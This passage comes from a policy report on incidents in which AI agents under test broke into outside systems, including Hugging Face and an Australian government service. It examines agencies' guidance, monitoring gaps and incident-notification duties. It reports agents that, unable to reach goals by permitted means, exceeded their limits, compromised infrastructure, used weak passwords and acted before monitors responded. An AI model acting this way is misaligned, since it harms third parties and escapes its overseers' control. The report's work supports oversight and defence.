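The agencies tell operators to make an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. These agents mostly had a clear goal and weren't uncertain, but they couldn't reach it by permitted means. An operator could add a rule for that situation, such as a limit on how long an agent may work without progress. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, so even a generous limit would have brought in a person before some of them ended. The retailer's delivery agent, with 300 late parcels and a deadline, would need the same limit.

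### How far to trust the accounts

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the organisations responsible for them, which chose what to publish. Anthropic's correction shows that an honest first account can still be wrong. Hugging Face is the only victim in these cases that published its own detailed investigation. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour at Hugging Face independently, and METR has agreed with Anthropic to do the same for Anthropic's incidents, but outsiders still depend on the companies for access to the records.

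Four groups of cases can't show how often agents do this. They were found because somebody looked for them, and few organisations can search millions of transcripts. Nearly all involved models with safeguards removed. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A retailer with a commercial assistant therefore faces a much smaller risk than these cases suggest.

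The agent in the Medicare case also lacked the usual safeguards, but its task was to research medical spending, which is ordinary office work. That makes the case harder to dismiss as a hacking test that went too far.

### How the agencies responded

The UK's NCSC issued a statement on the day AISI published. According to the UK Defence Journal, the statement didn't discuss individual cases, but it called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. The NCSC's chief technology officer said that detection after the fact would not be enough. The incidents support his view. Fifteen systems installed a malicious package within an hour, and OpenAI's agents did some of their worst damage between an alert and the response.

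The interim advice on agents followed on 20 August, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). DIGIT reports that the advice distinguishes between systems in which people approve each action, those that people watch and can intervene in, and those that run without human review. Several of the test agents were effectively in the last group. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants human oversight combined with technically enforced controls.

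The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. Information Age says the breach also gave the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The tabled messages suggest a simpler reform, routing any report from an AI company to staff on duty at night.

In *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, Thailand's response team, ThaiCERT, passed on advice for organisations that an agent might attack. The advice is to require strong authentication on anything that faces the internet, restrict outbound connections and treat outside code as untrusted. These measures are not new, and AISI similarly recommends standard cyber hygiene. This is sensible advice, since Anthropic's models got in partly through weak passwords.

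Two members of the US Congress acted first, introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and citing the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But it would require reports only of certain severe events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The breach took place during structured testing, so the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it.

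The practices NIST, NSA and CISA published in October fit these cases much better, because they cover agents in training and testing, and agents that break their limits even when no attacker is involved.

### Does advice for operators fit a developer's accident?

OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents, so they were operators as well as developers, and much of the agencies' earlier advice described what they had failed to do. The agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent, but OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for an internal service. They also recommend continuous monitoring, but OpenAI wasn't running its best monitors on the tests in question. OpenAI's retrospective check suggests that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The NCSC's later advice to block network connections by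 default would have helped at AISI.

The organisations mostly knew these measures and used some of them elsewhere. They had treated tests as less risky than products because they assumed that nothing inside a test is real. The agencies could correct this by adding a sentence saying that their advice on running agents applies in full to agents being tested.

Some of the advice can't apply to tests of a model's hacking ability, though. *Careful adoption* tells organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks, which can't measure that ability. AISI and the companies also remove safeguards to learn what a model could do without them, so those tests need stronger containment to compensate. The October practices come closest to recognising this.

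The larger gap in the guidance concerns outsiders affected by an organisation's AI system. The agencies' main documents tell an organisation how to protect its own systems, customers and suppliers. Hugging Face was involved only because it might have held the answers, and the open-source maintainer had no connection with AISI. Neither had a contract that entitled them to the agent's logs. The UK Code mentions "affected entities", but only to say that developers and operators "should" support them.

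A developer's incident plan therefore needs a section on notifying outsiders affected by its agents. It should name the person who will call them, at any hour, and set a deadline for the call that starts when staff first suspect that an agent has entered someone else's system. The caller should be able to give the times, the accounts involved and a list of what the agent read or changed. OpenAI was right to offer Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, but it did so 83 days after the breach.
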